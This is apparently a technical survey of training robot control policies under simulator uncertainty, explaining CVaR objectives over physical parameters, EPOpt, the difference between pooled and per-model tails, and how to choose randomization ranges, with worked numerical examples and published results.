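# Training robot policies on the worst tail of simulated physics: CVaR over simulator parameters and transfer to real robots

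## Background: simulators, physical parameters and tail risk

Many walking, flying and grasping robots run controllers trained in a physics simulator, a program that computes how a robot's body moves when its motors push on it. No simulator matches its robot exactly, so a controller that works in simulation can fail on the hardware. A common precaution is to train the controller in many copies of the simulator that differ in mass, friction, damping or delay, and to optimize its average result over all of them. A more cautious version optimizes the average over only the worst few percent of the copies, which is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known method for training robot controllers this way.

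### Why robots learn in simulation

Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error. A program tries commands, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts toward the commands that earned more. When the controller is a deep neural network, this takes a great many trials, which is why training in simulation has become common, as *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains. Collecting data on physical robots is slow and expensive. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites the robot controller RT-1, for which gathering about 130,000 demonstrations took 13 robots and 17 months. A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, and falls cause no damage. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Amazon's robotics group reports training walking policies for two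 humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

A policy can also be trained directly on the robot. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-legged robot to walk from scratch in about an hour of physical experience, but they had designed the robot to survive the wear and be easy to repair.

A few terms recur throughout. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into a command, nowadays usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting position until the robot fails or the time is up. The *return* is the total reward collected in one episode:

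R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. In the hopper task that Rajeswaran and colleagues used, a simulated one-legged robot's reward at each step is its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large motor torques, plus a bonus of 1 for not having fallen. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Starting positions vary, so the same policy's return differs somewhat between episodes, and training aims to maximize the expected return.

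### How a policy comes to exploit a simulator

Training reinforces any behavior that raises the simulated return, including behavior that exploits errors in the physics. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a soft robotic fish with a single motor, using a water model that computes force from the body's velocity at that instant and ignores the wake. Thrust in this model grows with the square of the tail's speed, which is proportional to the width of the stroke times its frequency, so a wide, slow stroke and a tiny, fast flutter can produce the same thrust. When the policy had free command of the motor, training converged on the flutter, a motion for which the team had never validated its fluid model. Capping the motor's speed did not help, because training then produced an even smaller stroke at a higher frequency.

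The team never ran the fluttering policy on the real fish, so its expected failure there is untested. They instead restricted the stroke frequency to the band in which they had fitted the fluid model, and the restricted policy reached 11 of 22 stationary targets in an outdoor pool.

Roboticists usually call the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the physical robot the *reality gap*. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for the mismatch between the two environments and calls the resulting difference in return the *performance gap*. The distinction is useful because a policy can transfer well from a poor simulator if it doesn't depend on what the simulator gets wrong.

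Part of the gap between the simulator and the real robot comes from wrong parameter values. Mass, friction and inertia are hard to measure precisely, and some of them drift as the robot ages. Another part comes from physics that the simulator simplifies or leaves out. Aljalbout and colleagues list links that bend under load, battery voltage that drops when the motors work hard, and parts that wear or heat up. An *unmodeled effect* is a feature of the real robot that no setting of the varied parameters reproduces. Varying the parameters directly addresses wrong values, but it is much less clear whether it also helps against unmodeled effects.

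### A family of models

*Simulator parameters* are the physical quantities that a user can set in a simulator. Rajeswaran and colleagues collect them in a list p and write M(p) for the resulting simulated model. For the hopper, p holds the torso's mass, the ground's friction, and the foot joint's damping and inertia. Every M(p) has the same state variables and commands, but the robot moves differently in each, and the rewards and starting positions may also differ.

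A *parameter distribution* P assigns probabilities to the possible values of p and can be interpreted as a belief about the real robot. Sampling p from P gives an *ensemble* of models. The policy does not receive p as an input, so it must act without knowing p, as it will on a real robot whose friction is unknown.

Write J(θ, p) for the expected return in M(p) of a policy with adjustable weights θ. *Domain randomization*, in the definition that Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give, looks for the weights that maximize

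J(θ) = E[J(θ, p)], with p drawn from P.

The goal is a policy with the highest average return over all the models, each weighted by its probability. Most implementations draw the parameters p once at the start of an episode and hold them fixed. Muratore and colleagues trace the idea of randomizing the simulator to Jakobi. In 1995, he and his co-workers added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during training and achieved arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Newer methods vary the physical parameters themselves.

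Why should training on many models help? Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, put one reason in exact form. Draw n models p₁, …, pₙ from P and find the policy with the best average return on those n. Then

E[max over θ of (1/n) Σ J(θ, pᵢ)] ≥ max over θ of E[J(θ, p)].

The score seen in training, averaged over random draws of the simulator parameters, is at least as high as the best score any policy could achieve over the whole parameter distribution. The difference is called the *simulation optimization bias*, and because of it, simulated scores tend to be too optimistic.

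For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to be light or heavy, and training selects one of three policies. The first returns 100 on the light robot and 0 on the heavy one, the second does the reverse, and the third returns 60 on both. Training on a single randomly drawn model always selects one of the first two, with a training score of 100. That policy averages 50 over both robots. The best possible average is 60, from the third policy, so the bias is 100 − 60 = 40. With two independent draws, the bias falls to 20, because half the time the draws differ and training selects the third policy. Muratore, Gienger and Peters prove in general that the expected training score cannot rise as the number of draws n grows.

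Sampling more parameter values does not correct an error that every version of the simulator shares. Varying the coefficients of the fish's fluid model changes the size of the thrust, but thrust still depends only on the current velocity, so a fast flutter would be rewarded in every version.

Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that under mild conditions, domain randomization can produce a policy close to the best possible one for the real world without using any real data. Their analysis also suggests that memory is useful, because a policy that uses recent history can respond to signs of which model it is in.

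### The mean of the worst outcomes

A robot can perform well on average across simulated models and still fall over in one of them. Two more terms describe the bad end of a distribution. The *ε-quantile* of a random quantity X, called value at risk in finance, is the smallest value x such that X ≤ x with probability at least ε. The *CVaR* of X at *tail level* ε is the mean of the worst fraction ε of outcomes. Some papers write α for ε, including *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014), which Rajeswaran and colleagues cite for their objective.

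Suppose a policy's returns in ten equally likely models are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The mean is 55 and the worst case is 10. At ε = 0.2, the tail contains the two worst models, the quantile is 20, and the CVaR is (10 + 20)/2 = 15. The CVaR is 10 at ε = 0.1, where the tail contains only the worst model, 30 at ε = 0.5, and 55 at ε = 1, where it equals the mean. When only part of a model's probability falls in the tail, its return is weighted by that part. At ε = 0.25, the tail includes half of the model with return 30, so the CVaR is (10 + 20 + 0.5 × 30)/2.5 = 18.

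A second policy that returns 40 in all ten models has a lower mean than the first (40 against 55) but a higher CVaR at ε = 0.2 (40 against 15). Which one to put on a robot depends on how serious a failure would be.

CVaR also has a formula that avoids sorting the outcomes first:

CVaR_ε(X) = max over η of { η − E[(η − X)⁺]/ε }

The superscript plus means that negative values count as zero. In words: choose a threshold η, find the average amount by which outcomes fall short of it, divide that by ε, and subtract the result from the threshold. The largest number that any threshold gives is the CVaR. For the ten models at ε = 0.2:

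| Threshold η | Average shortfall E[(η − X)⁺] | η − shortfall/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 |
| 30 | 3 | 15 |
| 40 | 6 | 10 |

The maximum is 15, reached at the quantile, 20, and at every other threshold up to 30, because no model has a return between 20 and 30. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, state the formula in this form for returns. It comes from *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, where Rockafellar and Uryasev used it to find low-risk portfolios. The formula is useful in practice because once η is fixed, only an ordinary expected value has to be maximized. Tamar and colleagues point out that robots add a complication, because a policy changes the distribution of outcomes it then faces, whereas an investor's choices generally don't affect asset prices.

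*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses the fact that CVaR equals the lowest mean obtainable by reweighting the outcomes, provided that no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/ε. At ε = 0.2 the factor is 5, so each of the ten models can go from a weight of 0.1 to at most 0.5. Putting 0.5 on each of the two worst gives a mean of 15 again. This makes CVaR appealing when the parameter distribution is itself a guess, because a high CVaR over models guards against having given the bad models too little weight, up to that factor. CVaR offers no guarantee about a model that the distribution gave zero probability, since multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

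### What one does not know, and what varies anyway

Returns differ between simulated episodes because of two kinds of uncertainty, which call for different treatment. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. For example, a robot's mass is a fixed number, and if nobody has measured it, weighing the robot would remove the uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness, such as the new error that joint sensors add to every reading, and it would remain even if we knew the mass and the typical size of the sensor errors exactly.

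Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call uncertainty epistemic if further information could reduce it and aleatoric if not, and warn that the classification depends on how the problem is set up. For example, a delivery robot that carries a different parcel on each trip has a total mass that varies at random, but installing a scale would make that uncertainty reducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data removes. Some ignorance survives any quantity of the data a system already collects, yet a single observation of another kind can remove it. A robot that only stands still would learn little about how slippery the floor is, even from a week of sensor recordings, but it would learn far more from one deliberate slide.

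The parameter distribution represents epistemic uncertainty, and EPOpt combines two older ways of handling it. Robust control typically assumes no distribution over models and designs for the worst case, while Bayesian reinforcement learning keeps a belief over models and updates it with data from the robot. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the belief but softened the worst case to a CVaR over models, which EPOpt approximates by learning only from the worst episodes in each batch.

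Their 2016 paper tested the method only in simulation, on the hopper and on a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, with other simulated models standing in for the real robot. He and Xu classify EPOpt as domain randomization that optimizes a lower tail instead of the mean, and at ε = 1 the two objectives are the same. Isolating the effect of the tail objective therefore requires a comparison with training at ε = 1 on the same ensemble. A comparison with a policy trained on a single model would mix that effect with the gains from randomization.

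## Deciding what the tail is taken over

The worst tenth of a policy's simulated results can mean the worst tenth of the models or the worst tenth of the episodes, and the two can favor different policies. Rajeswaran and colleagues state EPOpt's objective in terms of models. They look for the policy weights θ that maximize

∫ J(θ, p) P(p) dp over the set F(θ) = {p : J(θ, p) ≤ y}.

Here J(θ, p) is the policy's expected return in the model M(p), and the cutoff y gives F(θ) a total probability of ε. F(θ) therefore contains the fraction ε of models on which the policy does worst. The integral equals ε times the mean return over those models, so maximizing it also maximizes the CVaR of J(θ, p) at tail level ε. The set changes with the policy, so if training improves the policy on heavy robots, light robots may replace them in the tail.

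### The tail as a change of belief

The reweighting form of CVaR makes the guarantee behind this objective easier to see. Let an adversary multiply the probability of each p by a factor w(p) between 0 and 1/ε, with the factors averaging 1 under P. Then

CVaR_ε = min over w of E[w(p) J(θ, p)].

The proof is short. For any permitted w and any threshold η,

E[wJ] = η − E[w(η − J)] ≥ η − E[w(η − J)⁺] ≥ η − E[(η − J)⁺]/ε.

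The equality holds because w averages 1. The first inequality replaces negative values of η − J with zero, and the second uses w ≤ 1/ε. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula, the largest value of the right-hand side over all η is the CVaR, so no distortion can push the mean below it. The mean equals the CVaR when the distortion assigns a factor of 1/ε to every model whose J is below the ε-quantile, 0 to every model above it, and, at the quantile itself, whatever factor brings the average to 1. With η at the quantile, both inequalities become equalities. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use this formula for costs, where high values are bad and the minimum becomes a maximum. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) gives the same optimal factors for losses.

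If a model has probability ε or more, the adversary can move the entire belief onto it, because this multiplies the model's probability by at most 1/ε. The policy's mean return on that model is therefore at least the CVaR. The same is true of its average return over any group of models with a total probability of ε or more. For example, if the belief gives wet floors a total probability of 0.15 and ε = 0.1, the policy's average return over all the wet-floor models is at least the CVaR, although its return on the wettest floors may be lower.

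Statisticians use the argument to protect groups of people in a dataset. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) describes how a limit on the density ratio covers every subpopulation that satisfies it. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) also applies the argument in reverse, fixing an acceptable level of performance and estimating the smallest group size for which a model is still guaranteed to reach it. A robot builder could likewise fix the lowest acceptable mean return and look for the smallest ε at which the CVaR still reaches it.

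CVaR protects less against a model the further its probability falls below ε. Suppose a policy's return is 0 on one model with probability 0.02 and 100 on all the others. At ε = 0.1 the CVaR is (0.02 × 0 + 0.08 × 100)/0.1 = 80, so the policy gets a respectable score even though it fails completely on a model that the designer thought possible.

Under a continuous distribution, each parameter value has probability zero, so the CVaR does not bound the return at any particular value, including the true one. But the CVaR never exceeds the ε-quantile, so J(θ, p) is at least the CVaR with probability at least 1 − ε under the belief. At ε = 0.1, someone who trusts both the belief and the simulator can be 90 percent confident that the real robot's mean return will be at least the CVaR. For the worst 10 percent of cases, the CVaR gives the average return but no lower bound.

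Maximizing the ε-quantile directly would give the highest return that can be guaranteed with probability 1 − ε. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object that this criterion does not depend on how low returns fall below the quantile. Two policies with the same ε-quantile would score the same even if one stumbled in the worst models and the other destroyed the robot.

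### Models or episodes

EPOpt's algorithm differs from its stated objective in how it takes the tail. At each training step, it draws 240 models, runs one episode in each, and keeps the episodes whose returns are at or below the ε-quantile of the 240. A low return can come from a bad model or from bad luck in a good one, such as an awkward starting position, and one episode isn't enough to tell which. The algorithm therefore approximates the CVaR of single-episode returns, which vary with both the model and luck. This is a *pooled* tail, whereas the stated objective uses a *per-model* tail.

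The per-model CVaR, taken over each model's mean return, can differ greatly from the pooled CVaR, taken over single episodes. In a two-model example, model A has probability 0.9 and returns 0 one time in ten and 100 otherwise, for a mean of 90. Model B has probability 0.1 and always returns 50. At ε = 0.1, the worst tenth of the models is B, so the per-model CVaR is 50. When episodes are pooled, A's failures make up 9 percent of all episodes and fill nine tenths of the tail. B's episodes fill the remaining tenth, so the pooled CVaR is (0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 50)/0.1 = 5.

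The gap matters for training because it can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one change to the policy raises the return of the failures in A from 0 to 40 but lowers B's return to 20. Another change does not affect A and raises B's return to 80.

| Policy | Returns in A | Return in B | Per-model CVaR | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 or 100 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| First change | 40 or 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
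| Second change | 0 or 100 | 80 | 80 | 8 |

The first change scores better under the pooled objective, even though it makes the policy much worse on the model it already handled worst. Under the per-model objective, the second change scores better.

The pooled CVaR never exceeds the per-model CVaR, because an adversary who can reweight single episodes can also reweight whole models. It is therefore a conservative score, but training on it may focus mostly on episodes that went badly by chance.

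Pooling makes little difference if returns vary much less within models than between them. Rajeswaran and colleagues give some evidence that this is true of their hopper. For the policy trained at ε = 0.1, the 10th percentile of returns within a model, where only the starting conditions differ, is nearly the same as that model's mean. But they checked only the finished policy, and the spread within models may have been larger earlier in training. The small final spread may be partly a result of pooling, because training on a pooled tail penalizes variation within a model.

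Over thousands of episodes, a warehouse robot's random variation will average out, but a wrong friction value will affect every episode, so its owner should care about the mean return under each model. The pooled tail is the better objective for a robot that a single crash would destroy, because the cause of the crash matters less. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) deliberately pools by applying one risk measure to a belief over models, and shows that this penalizes commands with high epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

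Other methods treat bad luck and bad models separately. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) use a utility function U that gives low returns more weight. Averaging U(R) over episodes penalizes bad luck, while averaging U(E[R]) over models, where E[R] is a model's mean return, penalizes bad models. They argue that the second matters more in nearly deterministic systems such as self-driving cars, where most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. They also define a CVaR over the models' mean returns, which is the per-model tail. *SENTINEL* (2021) combines two risk measures, one for each kind of uncertainty, so that a designer can set them separately.

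### What it costs to rank models properly

The direct way to recover the per-model tail is to run several episodes in each model and rank the models by average return. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) describe this procedure in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* for a policy that must handle many tasks, which correspond to models here. They train on all runs of each task in the tail, including the lucky ones. In their experiments with this procedure, however, they ran each task only once.

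In the example of A and B, five episodes per model are nearly enough. A's five-episode average falls below 50 only if at least three of the five fail, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. The CVaR of the averages is 49.1, and B makes up 92 percent of the tail. This requires five times as many episodes, or a fifth as many models with the same number of episodes.

Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2015), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, worked out how to split a fixed budget of simulation runs between N models with M runs each. The error from sampling only N models shrinks as 1/√N, and ranking the models by noisy averages adds a bias that shrinks as 1/M. Both shrink at the same rate when N grows in proportion to M². In a test problem with equal amounts of randomness between models and between runs of the same model, at a tail level of ε = 0.05, the best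 split was 824 models with 13 runs each for a budget of 10,000, and 17,758 models with 57 runs each for a budget of a million.

These figures are for measuring the CVaR of a fixed system, and a training step uses far fewer episodes. If EPOpt's 240 episodes came from 60 models with four episodes each, the tail at ε = 0.1 would contain six models instead of 24. The ranking of models would be more reliable, but the tail would cover fewer kinds of robot.

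Sharing information between similar models reduces the number of runs needed. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) cites a result that one run per model can suffice if the mean varies smoothly enough with the parameters. In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. They train a critic, a network that predicts the return, with the simulator parameters as an input. To find the tail, they draw many parameter values, sort them by predicted return and average the lowest predictions. This takes no repeated episodes, but the accuracy of the ranking depends on the critic.

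### One robot, many models

The per-model tail raises a philosophical difficulty because it treats physical parameters as random, while the real robot has one mass and, on a given floor, one coefficient of friction. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines the real environment as one member of the simulator's family, with a single unknown parameter vector, and the randomization distribution as a prior over that vector. Rajeswaran and colleagues likewise call their distribution a "subjective belief".

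On this reading, a policy that does badly on 10 percent of the models will do badly on the robot day after day if the robot matches one of those models, and not otherwise. ε is therefore not the rate at which the policy fails on a given robot.

A designer who fully trusts the belief and wants the highest expected return should train on the plain average (ε = 1) rather than the tail. Lobo and colleagues prove that if the true model is a draw from the belief, the policy with the best average over that belief earns, in expectation, exactly the predicted return, so the plain average is not too optimistic in principle. If the objective includes the CVaR, the policy earns at least the predicted return. The simulation optimization bias is not a reason to use a tail objective either, since drawing more models can reduce it.

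The argument for caution is that a mistake can do serious harm and the belief about the simulator parameters may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues argue that the extremes of the mean response matter most when a decision can't be reversed, such as when a call center must fix its number of operators before it knows how many calls will come. Deploying a robot that might break on its first run is a similar decision. The plain average can favor a policy that fails on heavy robots if its returns on light ones are high enough, which doesn't help someone who owns a heavy robot.

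The reweighting form of CVaR allows for errors in the probabilities a designer assigns to simulator parameters. At ε = 0.1, for example, it covers the case where the designer gave heavy robots a probability of 0.05 but the correct value was 0.2.

This kind of caution can also decrease as more data comes in, while a fixed worst-case set stays the same. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study a related objective that applies CVaR to a belief at every time step, in problems with finitely many states. They prove that it underestimates a policy's true value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations used to form the belief, so four times as much data halves the underestimate at the same tail level.

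The main objection is that the result can be only as good as the prior. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) lists what happened to a walking robot when the randomization bounds were wrong. Overestimating the payload produced gaits that lifted the body too high and tipped it over. Underestimating it produced a low crouch that risked foot collisions and high joint torques. Overestimating the friction made the policy rely on traction that the real floor did not provide, so the robot slipped and fell. A tail objective would not have prevented this fall if every model in the ensemble had too much friction.

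The tail objective is also more sensitive than the average to implausible models in the prior. Suppose a policy returns 100 on every plausible model, and a designer mistakenly adds implausible models, with a total probability of 0.05, on which it returns 0. The average falls from 100 to 95, but the CVaR at ε = 0.1 falls from 100 to 50 because the implausible models make up half of the tail. Training would then focus on those models, possibly at the expense of performance on the real robot. Xie and colleagues describe the same dilemma for robust methods in general: too large a set of models can make a policy so conservative that it underperforms everywhere, and too small a set can leave out the target.

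### Harsher and milder objectives

Researchers have no agreed rule for how cautious the objective should be. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026), a preliminary study of planning with randomized models, still lists the right theoretical framework as an open question.

The harshest choice is the worst case, which is the limit of CVaR as ε approaches 0. It requires only a set of possible models, without probabilities, which helps a designer who cannot defend any particular distribution. The policy then depends entirely on where the designer sets the boundary of that set. Greenberg and colleagues add that in some problems the worst outcome is unavoidable. If the set includes a robot too heavy for its own motors, every policy fails on it, so worst-case performance cannot be used to distinguish good policies from bad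 ones, although CVaR over a larger fraction of models still can. Some worst-case methods do not use an ensemble. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, as He and Xu describe it, a second learned policy applies destabilizing forces to the robot during training.

In the milder direction, Lobo and colleagues mix the mean and the tail. Their *soft-robust* objective is

(1 − λ) · mean + λ · CVaR_ε,

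with λ between 0 and 1. (They write 1 − α for ε.) In the reweighting form, the adversary's factor for each model must now lie between 1 − λ and 1 − λ + λ/ε. At λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 the range is 0.5 to 5.5, whereas pure CVaR allows 0 to 10.

The important change in the mixture is the lower limit, which lets every model keep at least half of its original weight. Under pure CVaR, the adversary can give zero weight to every model outside the tail, so the policy's performance on the other 90 percent does not affect the objective as long as those models stay out of the tail.

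In the earlier example, one policy's returns run from 10 to 100 across ten models, and the steady policy always returns 40. The first has a mean of 55 and, at ε = 0.2, a CVaR of 15, so its mixed score is 55 − 40λ, against 40 for the steady policy. The steady policy therefore scores higher once λ exceeds 0.375. The mathematics does not determine which side of that value a designer should choose.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) avoids choosing a λ by first finding the best achievable CVaR and then picking the policy with the best mean among those that achieve it. It applies this to the total cost within a single known process, but the same ordering also makes sense when the tail is taken over models.

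Lobo and colleagues also show that finding the optimal policy for the mixture is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. The problem is already NP-hard for the plain average over models, so the difficulty does not come from using the tail. Practical methods aim for a good policy without proving that it is the best one.

A designer can also keep the average return as the objective and put the caution into a separate safety constraint. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding the models' disagreement to the safety cost.

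### Applying caution at every step

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the risk measure at a different point. Their method, RAMU, puts a separate distribution μ over transition models, meaning rules for what happens next, at every pair of a state s and a command a. The value Q of giving command a in state s then satisfies

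Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · ρ[E[Q(s′, a′)]].

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and command. The inner expectation averages over the random outcomes of one transition model. The risk measure ρ then combines these averages across the models drawn from μ. If ρ is a CVaR, only the worst fraction of the models counts at each step. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to letting an adversary reweight μ separately at every state and command.

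That adversary is much stronger than EPOpt's. For example, a robot might be equally likely to be heavy or light and make two moves. The heavy one earns 0 on the first move and 10 on the second, and the light one does the reverse. Each earns 10 in total, so the CVaR over whole models is 10 at every ε. A CVaR taken at each step, with ε = 0.5, uses the heavy robot's reward for the first move and the light robot's for the second, which gives a total of 0.

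Chow and colleagues explain the same contrast for the randomness within a single process. For the CVaR of an episode's total cost, the product of the adversary's factors along the episode may not exceed 1/ε. With a risk measure at every step, each factor may reach 1/ε, so over ten steps at ε = 0.1 the product can reach 10¹⁰ instead of 10. They call the per-step version very conservative.

For a fixed property such as mass, the per-step view also discards useful information. Lobo and colleagues give the example of a cancer patient whose response to early doses helps the doctor choose later ones, which makes sense only if the patient stays the same. A robot can similarly learn about its own weight from its first steps. The per-step view fits better when conditions change from moment to moment, as with gusts of wind or patchy ground.

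RAMU is practical because it needs data from only one training environment. It takes each observed change of state and stretches or shrinks every coordinate by a random amount, up to 20 percent in the experiments. It does this five times for each observed change, sorts the results by value and gives the worse ones more weight. The experiments used the Wang transform, a risk measure that shifts weight smoothly toward bad outcomes, whereas CVaR ignores every outcome better than a cutoff.

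Queeney and Benosman used five random seeds to train policies on five simulated tasks with a limit on unsafe behavior, then tested them in environments with altered physics. The table shows the share of policies that stayed within the limit across all tasks and test environments, and the reward relative to standard safe training.

| Training method | Safe | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training, one environment | 51% | 1.00 |
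| RAMU with a plain average over models | 74% | 1.05 |
| RAMU with risk aversion | 80% | 1.08 |
| Domain randomization, parameter varied in the tests | 76% | 1.14 |
| Domain randomization, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 |

The second and third rows differ only in the risk measure, so comparing them separates the effect of risk aversion from that of varying the model. Averaging over perturbed models raised the safe share by 23 points, and risk aversion added 6 more. The split might differ for EPOpt's objective, since RAMU uses a different risk measure and applies it at every step.

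The effect is larger in the two rows for domain randomization. The better version trained on some of the same altered environments that the tests used. Varying a different parameter instead lowered safety by 21 points, more than three times the gain RAMU got from risk aversion.

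## Choosing which parameters vary, and over what distribution

A designer usually has to choose the varied parameters and their ranges before there is any data from the robot. In Queeney and Benosman's tests, this choice mattered more for safety than risk aversion did. The choice matters even more with a tail objective, because the tail often consists of models near the edges of the distribution, where the designer's guesses are least reliable.

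### Width and tail level act together

Suppose a robot's mass differs from its nominal value by d kilograms, and the designer draws d uniformly between −w and w. A fast policy earns a return of 100 − 10d², and a cautious one earns 70 − 2d². The two returns are equal at d² = 3.75, so the fast policy is better whenever the real robot is within 1.94 kg of the nominal mass.

For both policies, the worst fraction ε of the models consists of those with |d| between (1 − ε)w and w. Over these models the mean of d² is

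m = w²(1 − ε + ε²/3),

so the tail scores are 100 − 10m and 70 − 2m. At ε = 1 this gives the plain average, with m = w²/3.

| Half-width w | Fast, ε = 0.1 | Cautious, ε = 0.1 | Fast, average | Cautious, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 91 | 68 | 97 | 69 |
| 2 kg | 64 | 63 | 87 | 67 |
| 3 kg | 19 | 54 | 70 | 64 |

At ε = 0.1, the cautious policy overtakes the fast one as the range widens from w = 1 kg to w = 3 kg. The switch happens at about w = 2.04 kg, compared with about 3.35 kg under the plain average. With the width fixed at 3 kg, the fast policy scores higher when ε is above about 0.79, and the cautious one scores higher when ε is below that. ε is therefore a poor guide to how cautious a policy is unless the range is also reported.

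If the real robot is at d = 0.5, choosing the cautious policy loses 28 points (69.5 instead of 97.5). At d = 2.5, it gains 20 (57.5 instead of 37.5). If the uniform belief with w = 3 is correct, the robot has a 65 percent chance of being close enough to nominal for the fast policy to be better. The cautious policy may still be sensible if the bad cases end with a broken robot.

The shape of the distribution matters too. If the range stays at ±3 kg but the probability falls linearly from a peak at d = 0 to zero at the edges, the tail scores at ε = 0.1 become 43 and 59. The cautious policy still scores higher, but by 15 points instead of 35.

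### Does the parameter need to vary at all?

Some policies transfer without randomizing the physics. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, to trot and pace in a simulator with fixed parameters, and the policies worked on the real robot. In earlier work with the same robot model, policies for similar gaits had needed further adaptation on the hardware.

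To see why, they disturbed one property at a time until the robot could no longer keep its balance for ten seconds. The trotting policy tolerated about 9 kg of added mass and a delay of 17 milliseconds in simulation, and 10 kg and 16 milliseconds on the real robot. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5 percent of the truth and the actual delay is typically under 4 milliseconds, so the likely errors were well within what the policy could already handle. Simulation matched the real robot less closely for pacing, where the policy tolerated 20 kg in simulation but only 8 kg on the robot.

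Varying mass, inertia, controller gain and delay during training did not make up for poor design choices. Policies trained with joint controllers four times as stiff still failed on the real robot, and so did policies trained without an estimate of the body's velocity.

Randomization also lowered the top trotting speed with the original design from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. In the pacing policies without velocity feedback, it raised the tolerated delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds but lowered the tolerated extra mass from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. The delay and mass figures are averages over only three training runs.

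When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, the delay the policy could tolerate rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on hardware. The Laikago did not need this randomization, but Xie and colleagues say the Minitaur, a smaller four-legged robot with a much slower control loop, did. According to He and Xu, the researchers who trained walking policies for the Minitaur first had to improve the simulated motors, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty.

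This suggests a test that takes little compute and can be run before training with randomization. A researcher trains one policy on the nominal model, varies each parameter separately until the policy fails, and compares the error at that point with the largest plausible error. If the largest plausible error is far smaller, the parameter is a poor candidate for randomization. However, the test can miss failures caused by combinations of errors, and the pacing result shows that simulation can overstate how much error a policy tolerates.

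Varying the surroundings can also help a policy discover a better strategy. In *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots*, Tiboni, Protopapa and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated soft trunk to lift a flat object near a wall. When the wall's position varied during training, the policy learned to use the wall as a support. It raised a 0.1 kg object by 8.0 mm on average, compared with 2.3 mm for policies trained with a fixed wall. The tests kept the wall in its usual place, so the gain came from better exploration during training, not from robustness to a moved wall.

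### Choosing the ranges

There is still no standard way to choose the ranges. He and Xu (November 2026) describe them as largely empirical, meaning that engineers mostly set them by trial and error. Attempts to automate the choice go back several years.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) showed in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* that default choices can be far from the best. They trained policies for a hopper and a two-legged walker in one simulator, DART, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, which stood in for the real world. Each of the 9 hopper parameters and 15 walker parameters had its own normal distribution, initially centered on DART's value with a variance of 1. An outer search then adjusted the means and variances to raise the return in MuJoCo, training a new policy for each candidate distribution.

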